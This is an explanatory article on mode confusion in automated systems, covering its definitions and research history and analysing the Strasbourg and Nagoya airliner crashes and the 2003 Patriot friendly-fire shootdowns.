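# Mode Confusion in Automated Systems

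## What a mode is and how operators come to be wrong about it

Mode confusion occurs when the person supervising an automated system has a false belief about which mode it is in or what that mode will do. Airline pilots, missile crews, ships' officers and drivers have all acted on such beliefs, and some of the accidents that followed were fatal. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of the early research concerned airliner cockpits.

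A mode is a state in which a system follows a particular set of rules for turning inputs into actions. Caps lock is the usual example. The A key produces "a" when caps lock is off and "A" when it is on. Someone who types half a sentence in capitals without noticing that caps lock is on has made a mode error, which is an action that would be right in the mode the person assumes but is wrong in the active one.

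Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode a system is in, while a mode error is an action that is wrong for that mode, and one can occur without the other. A person can wrongly believe for an hour that caps lock is off and make no error because they never touch the keyboard. Accident investigators often face this distinction because flight recorders store actions but not beliefs.

Mode awareness means knowing the current mode, what it will do next and what will make it change. A driver using cruise control has it if she knows that the car is holding 110 kilometres an hour, that it will try to hold the same speed up the next hill, and that touching the brake will cancel cruise control. Her understanding of how cruise control behaves is her mental model. She can check it against what the car is doing by looking at a small light on the dashboard. The light is a mode annunciation, which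 is a display, light or sound that indicates which mode is active or armed.

An armed mode is one that somebody has selected but that becomes active only when a condition is met. A washing machine with its timer set for five in the morning is armed. Autopilots often use armed modes. For example, a pilot can arm a mode that will follow the runway's radio beam, and the aircraft carries on as before until it meets the beam.

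An indirect mode change is one that the operator did not directly command. Braking with cruise control on is a mild case, because the driver asked only to slow down and the car also turned cruise control off. Many cars also turn it off when the wheels slip, even if the driver has not pressed a pedal.

### From text editors to autopilots

The idea started with research on slips. In *Errors in Human Performance*, Donald Norman (1980), a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, studied the mistakes that highly skilled people make when running complex and demanding systems. A year later, in *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as the error of doing something one did not intend. In his theory, a sequence of actions has a parent schema, roughly a stored plan such as "drive to work", and child schemas for its parts. Each child schema runs when conditions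 match its trigger.

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman sorted slips into three major categories and put mode errors under errors in forming the intention. The typist correctly carried out the intention to type an "a", but that action suited a different state of the machine, so more typing practice would not have prevented the error.

This early work mostly dealt with devices like word processors, which are forgiving. The user works at their own pace, the device changes only when the user acts on it, and a wrong result usually appears on the screen within seconds. Sarter and Woods (1995) argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that the old concept was too narrow for highly autonomous systems, citing studies of airline pilots in simulators and in service.

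In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) describe how an aircraft's flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, changes mode. It does so when the pilot tells it to, but also when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or when the current settings would lead to an unsafe condition. So a pilot can be right about the mode at one moment and wrong a second later without having touched anything.

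This allows errors of omission, which a typewriter or text editor could not produce. Confusion about a text editor does damage only when the user acts on it, which makes the error one of commission. A pilot who does nothing while the autopilot flies the wrong profile has made an error of omission, and the aircraft keeps flying that profile until somebody intervenes. Sarter and Woods also insisted that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine on which the same action has different effects at different times.

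Mode confusion arises under supervisory control, in which an operator sets goals for an automated system and monitors it instead of controlling the process by hand. A pilot flying by hand feels every correction, whereas a pilot supervising a flight management system enters an altitude or a speed and the computer operates the engines and control surfaces. The supervising pilot has less to do by hand but must keep track of the automation's behaviour as well as the aircraft's. Pilots don't watch the mode annunciations continuously, and for most of a flight they don't need to, but they do need to predict when the mode will change and look at the display then. A faulty mental model therefore gives the pilot the wrong expectation and also leads the pilot to look elsewhere when the display would have corrected it.

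Sarter and Woods illustrated this with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had entered a mode named OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the chosen speed by pitching the nose. There were at least three ways into that mode:

- pulling the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude
- pulling the speed knob while another mode, EXPEDITE, was active
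- selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was already levelling off at the previous one

The last of these contributed to the crash. The aircraft was within 200 feet of its earlier target altitude when the pilot dialled in a lower one, and the mode changed. Sarter and Woods reasonably inferred from the pilot's actions that he did not know the aircraft was so close to the old target, expected no mode change, and so probably did not look for one. The crew found out about the mode change ten seconds before impact, when the engines were at idle.

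An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, whatever the cause. Mode confusion is a common one. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found the risk greatest when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about present and future behaviour is weak. They also noticed that crews mostly discover the mismatch from what the aircraft does, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then, the crew has less time to recover.

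### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, flight 148 from Lyon, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter, flew into a wooded mountain while descending to Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. A commission of investigation published its findings in the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

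The crew had planned one approach and the controller expected another. When the crew learned that their choice meant a delay, they switched late in the flight to a less familiar procedure and accepted radar guidance to shorten it. The captain, who was flying, made the turns with the autopilot in heading mode.

On this aircraft the lateral and vertical modes come in pairs, and a single button switches between them. Heading is paired with vertical speed, which the pilot sets as a descent rate in feet per minute, and track is paired with flight path angle, which the pilot sets as a slope in degrees. The captain used heading mode for the turns, so he was also in vertical speed mode. Air Inter's procedure called for switching to the other pair before the final turn, and the commission thought he might have delayed switching because heading mode made the controller's instructions easier to follow.

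Both vertical modes used the same knob and window. A slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33" because the window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet a minute. About four minutes before the descent, the captain had briefed the approach as a slope of 3.3 degrees.

The difference between the two readings is easy to work out. The rate of descent is the speed over the ground multiplied by the tangent of the angle. A knot is one nautical mile, or 6,076 feet, per hour, so for a 3.3 degree slope at about 145 knots:

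145 × 6,076 ÷ 60 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet a minute

The commission's figure for a normal descent was about 800 feet a minute, which fits a ground speed slightly lower than the aircraft's 170 knots or so. The aircraft settled at 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times as fast, which at its ground speed is a slope of about 11 degrees.

The aircraft began its descent from 5,000 feet at the right distance from the airport. It hit the mountain 58 seconds later, about three nautical miles further on, at 2,620 feet. On a 3.3-degree slope, it would have descended only about 1,050 feet over the same distance and cleared the 2,710-foot summit by more than 1,000 feet.

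The recorder did not store which vertical mode was active, so the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's investigators had to infer it. Switching the mode pair during the last turn would have left a jolt in the recorded aileron movement, and they found none. The steepest slope a pilot could select, 9.9 degrees, would have produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet a minute. In simulation, the autopilot began easing off shortly before its target, at about 1,965 feet a minute in angle mode and 2,250 in vertical speed mode, and the recorder showed 2,250. The commission concluded, convincingly, that vertical speed was almost certainly the active mode.

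What the captain believed is a different matter. The commission kept three explanations.

- The crew thought they were in angle mode. Either the captain forgot to change over (or forgot that heading brings vertical speed with it), or he tried to change and pressed the wrong button. The commission rated this "quite probable".
- The captain knew he was in vertical speed mode and dialled "33" anyway, because 3.3 was the number from his briefing and he was busy with something else. The commission rated this "quite probable" as well.
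- The control panel malfunctioned. The commission rated this "very improbable" in its conclusions.

It also wrote that it could not establish the reason for the descent rate with any certainty. The US Federal Aviation Administration's summary of the crash, *Airbus A320-111*, goes further than the French text and reports that the investigators considered the mode mix-up highly probable.

Under the second explanation, Strasbourg is not a case of mode confusion as defined above, because a captain who knows the mode and what it does but enters the wrong number has made a slip. The official investigators gave this explanation the same rating as the more famous one, so the accident is not a clear example.

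There is some outside evidence for mode confusion in the famous case. The commission found at least two earlier incidents, in different countries, in which crews had confused the same two modes. Neither the manufacturer nor the certification authorities had known of them. At least one airline had already forbidden its crews to use the angle mode, to avoid the cost of the extra training it thought necessary. The earlier incidents show that pilots did make this mistake, though they don't establish what happened in the famous case.

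Whichever explanation is right, the panel made the error easy. The digits in the window were three times the size of the letters naming the mode. One click of the knob was worth 0.1 degrees in one mode and 100 feet a minute in the other, so 33 clicks from zero gave "-3.3" or "-33", and the pilot could not feel the difference. The button for changing the pair was in the middle of the panel, away from the knob, and an identical button right beside the knob switched the altitude reading to metres. Sarter and Woods used the same window as an example and pointed out that the two values look alike on the display but sound quite different when a pilot says them aloud. According to the FAA, the display gained two zeros after the accident, so a descent of 3,300 feet a minute now reads "-3300".

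### Five routes to a false belief

Strasbourg and Bangalore already show several ways of going wrong, and others turn up in other machines. Five cover most of the ground.

1. The operator forgot a mode they had chosen. Caps lock is the household version. At Strasbourg this would be the captain who selected heading for the turns and no longer had in mind, a few minutes later, that vertical speed had come along with it.

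2. The system changed mode itself. The operator's belief was true when they formed it and went out of date without any action that they would recognise as a mode change. Bangalore fits here.

3. Another person or console changed the mode. In a shared house, somebody else sets the thermostat to "away". Sarter and Woods noted that keeping track gets harder when several people can give a system instructions without each other's consent, and harder again when they have different habits in using it.

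4. An intended change never took effect. The speaker on a video call clicks "mute", the click misses, and the speaker carries on as if muted. The Strasbourg version is the captain pressing the altitude button in the belief that he had just selected angle mode.

5. The operator knew the mode but not what it would do. A driver who has been crawling through a village presses "resume" on the cruise control, knowing perfectly well what is switched on, and the car accelerates hard towards a motorway speed that she set an hour ago.

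More than one of these can apply to the same case. At Bangalore the system changed mode on its own, but a pilot with a complete mental model and an accurate idea of the altitude would have expected the change.

The different routes to mode confusion call for different repairs. A brighter annunciation might help someone who has forgotten a mode, but it does much less for the driver who presses "resume", because she can read the light on her dashboard and already believes what it shows. When an intended mode change has failed, the sign is usually a display that did not change when it should have. The Strasbourg commission remarked that a pilot who had pressed the wrong button would have had to notice the absence of a change.

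### Overtrust, inattention and equipment failure

Other problems can cause similar accidents. Mode confusion was probably involved if the operator would have acted differently when correctly told which mode was active and what it would do. Under the first explanation of the Strasbourg crash, the captain would have reached for the button at once, whereas under the second he would have said he already knew, at least until he looked at the number again.

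Overtrust means overestimating how well a system does its job. For example, a driver may know that lane-keeping is on and that it sometimes loses the lane, but still read messages on a phone. Telling this driver which mode is on would not help, because the driver already knows.

The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain of Air Inter 148 noticed the speed was too high and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why the aircraft was speeding up. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's investigators took this as a sign that he was almost totally confident the autopilot would do what he had asked, or what he thought he had asked. His confidence was justified in a narrow sense. If the panel was working, the autopilot did what the settings called for, and he was mistaken about the settings.

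Inattention is a separate problem, because someone who never looks at a display may have no belief about the mode at all. Inattention mostly lets a false belief persist. For about the last 40 seconds of the flight, the vertical speed needle was at the end of its scale and the reading should have been amber, a colour that marks an abnormal value. Both pilots were absorbed in lining the aircraft up with the runway, and neither called out the height check due at nine nautical miles. They were also new to the type, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. All of this helps to explain why nobody caught the error in 58 seconds, but not where the "33" came from.

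In an equipment failure, the machine does not behave as designed, so even an operator with perfect mode awareness would get the wrong result. The commission took this possibility seriously because, eight months after the crash, a faulty control panel on another Air Inter A320 had corrupted the selected descent rate on three flights. The commission could not rule out the same fault at Strasbourg. But that was one defective panel in about 1.4 million flight hours, or roughly one per million. Confusions between the two modes that went unnoticed for some time seemed to occur about once in 100,000 hours, ten times as often, and the commission thought incident reporting tended to undercount them.

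Sometimes an equipment failure causes mode confusion. The investigators knew of cases in which the button for changing modes had not worked. A pilot who presses such a button and does not check the display will wrongly believe that the mode has changed.

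## The Patriot shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 in 2003

On 2 April 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Patriot is a ground-based system for destroying aircraft and missiles. Its crews had to track two separate settings, and an order that only prepared the launchers under one combination of settings fired them under another.

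The Army's boards of inquiry wrote classified reports, so most of the public evidence about the mode comes from one engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalled that the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre emailed in 2004 to ask how anyone stays vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". That email prompted the laboratory's study of the shootdowns, which Hawley led.

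### Engagement mode and launcher status

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and up to eight launchers. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles in the van, and nobody mans the radar or the launchers during a battle. The van's computer fires a missile by sending a command to a launcher over a radio or fibre-optic link. A battalion normally has six batteries and a similar van of its own. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army field manual, an officer called the tactical director works there with an assistant, and a panel between their consoles displays the status of every battery.

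The crew in the battery's van selects one of two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, according to the Department of the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the computer detects and processes targets, while the operators choose which ones to engage and do so by hand. In automatic mode, the computer chooses and engages targets, and the operators mainly monitor it, although they can override it.

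If the crew does nothing, the system launches a missile in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. An inattentive crew may therefore let an enemy missile through in semi-automatic mode or kill a friendly pilot in automatic mode. In both modes, the crew can still abort an interceptor in flight.

Patriot's two modes were based on different systems. The semi-automatic mode was a modest step up from Hawk, the Army's previous anti-aircraft missile. One of the prime contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic logic was adapted from Safeguard. This was the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles, which the country deployed briefly in the 1970s and gave up as part of an arms treaty. Once Safeguard was authorized to engage, its computer controlled the rest of the battle. Hawley considered that reasonable for a system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear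 war at the edge of space, where no fighters fly. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where it is far easier to mistake one object for another.

Hawley described automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none" because it had few "decision leverage points", or places where operators could influence the computer's logic during an engagement. Crews entered identification criteria and protected areas beforehand, but once an engagement was under way, they could do little except let it run or stop it. The override in the Army's manual lets operators stop an engagement, which is useful only if they already suspect that something is wrong.

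When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because engaging a ballistic missile was too complex and too quick for people to control each step. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from MIT, puts the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes and allows operators 10 to 60 seconds of that to verify the threat. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army came out of the war very confident in automatic mode.

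Launcher status, either standby or ready, is set separately from the engagement mode. In every engagement mode, only a ready launcher can fire. The table shows the result of each combination when the computer has classified a track, its running record of one object, as an incoming missile.

| Engagement mode | Launchers at standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No missile leaves. An operator would have to authorise the shot, and somebody would also have to bring a launcher to ready. | The battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. |
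| Automatic | No missile leaves until a launcher comes to ready. The battery then fires with no further authorisation. | The battery fires unless an operator stops it. |

Hawley does not describe semi-automatic with launchers at standby, so that cell follows from the definitions of the two settings.

In the top row, an order to bring the launchers to ready is a precaution that lets them fire later. In the bottom row, with a hostile track already on the screen, the same order causes the system to fire. Automatic engagement with launchers at standby is much like an autopilot's armed mode, and takes effect when a launcher becomes ready.

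### From standby to launch

The batteries were using the bottom-left combination because of an earlier shootdown. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait had shot down a British Tornado bomber and killed both crew members. Commanders then had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the engagement mode on automatic, apparently because they wanted a second look at each track before allowing a shot. Semi-automatic mode would also have provided a second look, and the word "ready" would have been harmless in that mode. Commanders probably did not use it because the Army thought it was too slow for ballistic missiles.

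On 2 April the Patriots were covering the Army's 3rd Infantry Division, which was advancing north near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad. White and his wingman were flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's van, where the staff also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. This account comes from a US Central Command summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command, which ran the war, found that the matching reports made everybody more confident that the missile was real.

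There was no missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

The tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the hostile track was already in the system, so the first available launcher engaged it as soon as the launcher's status changed, with no further operator input needed.

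The Patriot battery launched two interceptors. Older Patriot missiles explode near their target, but the newer PAC-3 destroys its target by hitting it, using its own seeker to steer during the last part of the flight. According to Hawley, the PAC-3's seeker began searching where the ballistic missile should have been, found nothing, and detected the nearby Hornet.

White radioed that he had seen two launches, which appeared as white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. White's father said Navy officials gave him this account, as reported in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's reformatted copy of an NBC News story. The wingman returned safely to the carrier.

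### What the tactical director intended

Hawley thought that the tactical director wanted only to prepare for an engagement. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or, under pressure, forgot that bringing a launcher to ready would make it fire. Either would be mode confusion. If he did not know the mode, a clear display of it for each battery in the battalion van might have helped. If he forgot what readying a launcher would do, he needed a procedure, such as switching the batteries to semi-automatic before anybody touched the launchers.

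The arrangement made both mistakes easy. The engagement mode was set in the batteries' vans, and the tactical director sat in a different van. The standby policy was also only about ten days old. Before it, the launchers of a battery in automatic mode were presumably already at ready, so a director would seldom have had reason to give this order with a hostile track on the screen.

Central Command's summary gives a different impression. According to the passages quoted by NBC News Clone, the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which the two interceptors launched. Central Command added that somebody had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but gave no details.

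Other accounts attribute the launch more directly to people. In The Washington Post's paraphrase, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* describes an operator firing them, and its title refers to "approval to fire". It also wrongly assigns the Patriot to the Navy. Both accounts look like loose retellings of Central Command's sentence rather than separate evidence that a person authorised the shot. An order to "launch status" sounds a lot like an order to ready the launchers, and the quoted sentence does not identify anyone as having fired.

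Central Command wrote as if the staff had decided to shoot, whereas Hawley wrote that the tactical director had not yet decided. Whether this was mode confusion depends on which account is right. If Hawley's is, the director would have held back the order if someone had told him that the launchers were in automatic mode and would fire. But a director who believed that a missile was about to land on American troops, and who wanted it shot down, would have given the order anyway. His error would have been misidentifying the track, not misunderstanding the mode.

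Hawley's version is more credible on this point. His team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. The public summary was short, and neither news report about it mentions an engagement mode. The omission is conspicuous because the mode was an obvious possible cause from the start. Within weeks of the shootdown, Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, predicted in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that investigators would look closely at the mode.

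Still, Hawley published this account 14 years after the event and called it a mostly personal story. He does not quote the tactical director, and his statement that the director "either did not know or did not remember" seems to be an inference from the director's actions. The Strasbourg investigators also had difficulty determining what the captain knew.

The sources also disagree about what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken the Hornet itself for a missile. Hawley (2007) wrote much the same in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on the Army's programme for designing equipment around its users. His later account instead describes the false track with no missile behind it.

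Both kinds of error seem to have happened in that war. Robert Riggs, a CBS-11 News reporter with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft were showing up on Patriot radars as incoming missiles (CBS-11 News, 2004). In a 2004 Register article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Riggs added that some of the supposed missiles did not exist at all. He also described a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, bursting into a command post and shouting at the crew not to shoot.

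Two batteries reported the same missile, which fits a real aircraft better than a false track, unless interference affected both radars. But Central Command never explained how anyone could mistake a plane for a much faster missile, and if the track was false, no one did. The question about the mode does not depend on which explanation is right, because a battery in automatic mode would have fired on either kind of track once a launcher was ready.

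### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand for failing to stop the engagement. The board held that he had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley called this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. He thought the reprimand was unwarranted. The crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubted that the crew that fired on the Hornet knew for certain what it had hit.

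The board had a point, because automatic mode is usually justified by a person's ability to stop it, and that justification fails if nobody has a duty to try. But the timing supports Hawley's view. If the tactical director thought he had only prepared the launchers, he had to realise that missiles were in the air, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and then get an abort order to the right van. By the father's account, the pilot saw the launches less than ten seconds before the impact.

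It is unclear whether anyone ever issued the reprimand. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the case warranted no disciplinary action. This does not necessarily contradict Hawley, since a commander can decline to impose a punishment that a board recommends. The summary took more than 20 months to appear, partly because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings.

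### The Tornado was a misclassification

The Tornado shootdown, which is often mentioned alongside this one, had a different cause. The British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London). Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that it was coming straight at them.

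The computer classified tracks partly by flight profile. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq had.

A second safeguard, identification friend or foe (IFF), failed. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge, but the Tornado's did not answer. The most likely reason was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the crew wrongly believed that their transponder was working. They had set the switches correctly, so this was an equipment failure and not mode confusion. The aircraft could also have replied to a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded that code.

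The Patriot crew fired one missile in self-defence, within the rules of engagement. US investigators agreed, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A colleague's reminder about the engagement mode would have changed nothing, because the crew thought a missile was about to hit them and meant to shoot it down.

The Ministry of Defence listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributing factors. "Autonomous" referred to the battery's limited connection to the rest of the force, and the Ministry wrote plainly that the crew launched the missile. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Flight International (2004) gave this reason correctly, but in the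 same sentence it described the system as being in "autonomous mode", which could easily be taken to mean that the battery fired by itself.

Bertuccelli noted that the shootdowns were believed to have happened in automatic mode, but he offered no evidence specific to the Tornado. Even if he was right, the crew was mistaken about the aircraft rather than the mode.

Estimates of how long the crew had also vary. The Ministry of Defence put the time at about one minute, and Hawley at less than ten seconds. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, gave three minutes between the aircraft's classification and its destruction. These figures may cover different parts of the engagement.

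The British board also judged that, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This supports the standby policy, since commanders were probably right that a delay could save a friendly aircraft. However, they created the delay by adding a second condition to an automatic mode, and ten days after the Tornado shootdown an officer apparently met that condition without meaning to fire.

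### What the Army changed and what it left undone

After the Hornet loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, first withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each battery then needed specific permission for every engagement. Hawley pointed out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

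Two of the 11 engagements by US units in the war had hit friendly aircraft. For the longer term, Hawley's team recommended that the Army rethink the operators' role and train more expert crews. A month later the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended moving Patriot away from full automation towards a "man-in-the-loop" design and including surprises in training exercises. The Army wrote new software and tried out a larger command post, called a Fire Coordination Center, to take over firing decisions from the two people in a van.

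The first results, from the Army's 2006 tests of the new software and the command post, were poor. Hawley found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had completed their training events without reaching the expected standard of performance. The Army's evaluators concluded that the current training standard did not fully prepare operators for the demands of the upgraded system. The request to release the software mostly left out these problems.

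By 2017 Hawley reported some progress. The Army had accepted that the system is not always right, which he thought was perhaps the most important change. It had added oversight to firing decisions, and instructors now taught crews how to question a track's classification. But training was not much longer than before, and most of the new material had been added to old courses. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley also sharply criticized the official requirement for "positive human control", a forerunner of current US policy on autonomous weapons, because in his experience a unit could satisfy it by having "a warm body" at the console.

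Most of these measures would have done more to prevent the Tornado shootdown than the Hornet shootdown. Training a crew to question a track makes a wrong classification less likely to kill somebody, but it does not teach a tactical director that "ready" means "fire" while the batteries are in automatic. The extra oversight of firing decisions and the Defense Science Board's advice to keep a person in the loop come closest to addressing the mode problem, because requiring separate authorisation to fire would again let crews ready the launchers without firing them.

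### Later friendly-fire losses

A friendly-fire loss involving an automated weapon is not necessarily a case of mode confusion. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* quoted a Central Command statement from that day calling it an apparent case of friendly fire. Classifying it as mode confusion would also require knowing how the crew had set the ship's weapons and what they believed about those settings.

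In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters to friendly fire over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Early reports disagreed about the weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* pointed to a fighter, and AirData News added that a single Kuwaiti Hornet may have fired three missiles. New Lines Magazine considered a Kuwaiti Patriot more likely. None of these reports attributes the losses to a weapon system's mode. If one pilot fired three missiles at three aircraft, the pilot presumably meant to fire, which would make this a misidentification, like the Tornado shootdown. If a Patriot was responsible, investigators would need to establish its engagement mode, the status of its launchers and what the crew believed about both.

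## The Nagoya crash of 1994

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, stalled on its approach to Nagoya in Japan and crashed beside the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. As with the Patriot launchers, the trouble came from a combination of two settings, here a flight mode named go-around and an engaged autopilot. Unlike the tactical director in Iraq, who may not have known which mode his batteries were in, the captain at Nagoya named the active mode aloud, but he still could not get the aircraft out of it.

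Pilots use go-around mode to abandon a landing. It increases thrust and guides the aircraft into a climb with the wings level. On the A300-600R, each thrust lever has a go lever just below its knob, which the pilot pulls with a finger to select the mode. The finger pulls in the same direction as the hand does when reducing thrust. The first officer was flying by hand, with both autopilots off, when he triggered a go lever by accident. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) could not establish why. He may have been feeling for the button that disconnects the automatic throttle, or adjusting the thrust.

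### The last 100 seconds

The times below are local, and the heights are approximate pressure altitudes, which differ somewhat from the height above the ground.

| Time (p.m.) | Height (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14:05 | 1,070 | The first officer triggers the go lever. Thrust rises and the aircraft drifts above the glide path, the radio beam that leads down to the runway. |
| 8:14:10 | 1,040 | The aircraft levels off. The captain tells the first officer that he has triggered the lever. |
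| 8:14:18 | 1,040 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which go straight into go-around mode. The first officer is already pushing the control column forward. |
| 8:14:37 | 880 | The stabilizer, the large horizontal surface at the tail, is almost at its nose-up limit. |
| 8:14:49 | 700 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots. Two seconds later he says he still cannot push the nose down. |
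| 8:14:57 | 570 | An automatic protection against stalling adds thrust. |
| 8:15:03 | 500 | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward. The aircraft starts to climb anyway. |
| 8:15:11 | 600 | The captain gives up the landing and increases thrust again, with the nose already 21.5 degrees up. |
| 8:15:25 | Climbing | The aircraft stalls. A second later the nose reaches its steepest angle, 52.6 degrees up. |
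| 8:15:31 | 1,730 | The climb ends and the nose drops. |
| 8:15:45 | Ground | The aircraft hits the ground, still stalled, with its nose about 4 degrees up. |

### Elevator against stabilizer

The control column moves the elevator, a hinged surface along the back edge of the stabilizer. The stabilizer also tilts, more slowly, to trim the aircraft, balancing it so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. On this aircraft the stabilizer and elevator together have about three times the area of the elevator alone, and moving the stabilizer one degree has a much larger effect than moving the elevator one degree.

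When the autopilots engaged, the first officer was holding the elevator 3.5 degrees nose-down to get back to the glide path. The autopilots, in go-around mode, commanded a climb. To protect against a faulty autopilot, Airbus had fitted a device that let a pilot overpower the autopilot's elevator motor by pushing with about 20 kilograms of force. But the device released only the elevator. The autopilots remained engaged and still controlled the stabilizer, so they trimmed against the push. In about 18 seconds the stabilizer went from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up.

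At first the effects of the elevator and the stabilizer roughly cancelled out. The first officer had also reduced thrust, and the aircraft began descending again, so for some seconds the approach may have seemed to be returning to normal. He pressed the trim switch three times, probably to reduce the force needed on the control column, but the switch does not work while an autopilot is engaged.

In most other modes, a push of 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot. Go-around and the last part of an automatic landing were exceptions, presumably so that an accidental knock on the column could not disconnect the autopilot near the ground.

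Disconnecting the autopilots at 8:14:49 stopped them from trimming further but left the stabilizer where it was. As speed fell, the wings met the air at a steeper angle, and at 11.5 degrees the stall protection increased thrust. An A300's engines hang below its wings, so more thrust also pushes the nose up. Normally a pilot can easily hold the nose down, but with the stabilizer almost fully nose-up the elevator was not powerful enough. When the captain decided to go around, thrust increased again, and partly retracting the flaps made the pitch-up worse.

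### Knowing the name of the mode

The captain could name the mode, but neither he nor the first officer seems to have known how to change it. At 8:14:30 the captain told the first officer that he was using go-around mode and to disengage. At 8:14:45 the captain said that it was still in go-around, and the first officer answered, "Yes, sir."

The LAND button was the obvious way to leave go-around mode, but it had no effect while that mode was active. A pilot first had to select another vertical or lateral mode, such as vertical speed or heading. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission inferred that the crew had tried only the LAND button. Leaving go-around would have disconnected one of the two autopilots, and the recorder showed no such disconnection. Shortly after the first officer switched the autopilots off, the captain asked, "I, that land mode?" A failed attempt is therefore likely,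 although nobody on the recording describes pressing the button.

Even a pilot who found a working button could have wrongly concluded that go-around mode was off. According to the commission, selecting only vertical speed removed the words GO AROUND from the display but left part of the mode active. To turn it off completely, the pilot also had to change the lateral mode, and the manual did not explain this.

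France's accident investigation bureau, the Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents (BEA), disputed part of this in comments printed with the report. The captain's first order was only "disengage it", and the BEA thought he could have meant the automatic throttle. He did tell the first officer to "disengage that throttle" 14 seconds later. The first order is ambiguous, but the commission's reading of the order at 8:14:30 is stronger because the captain had just named the mode.

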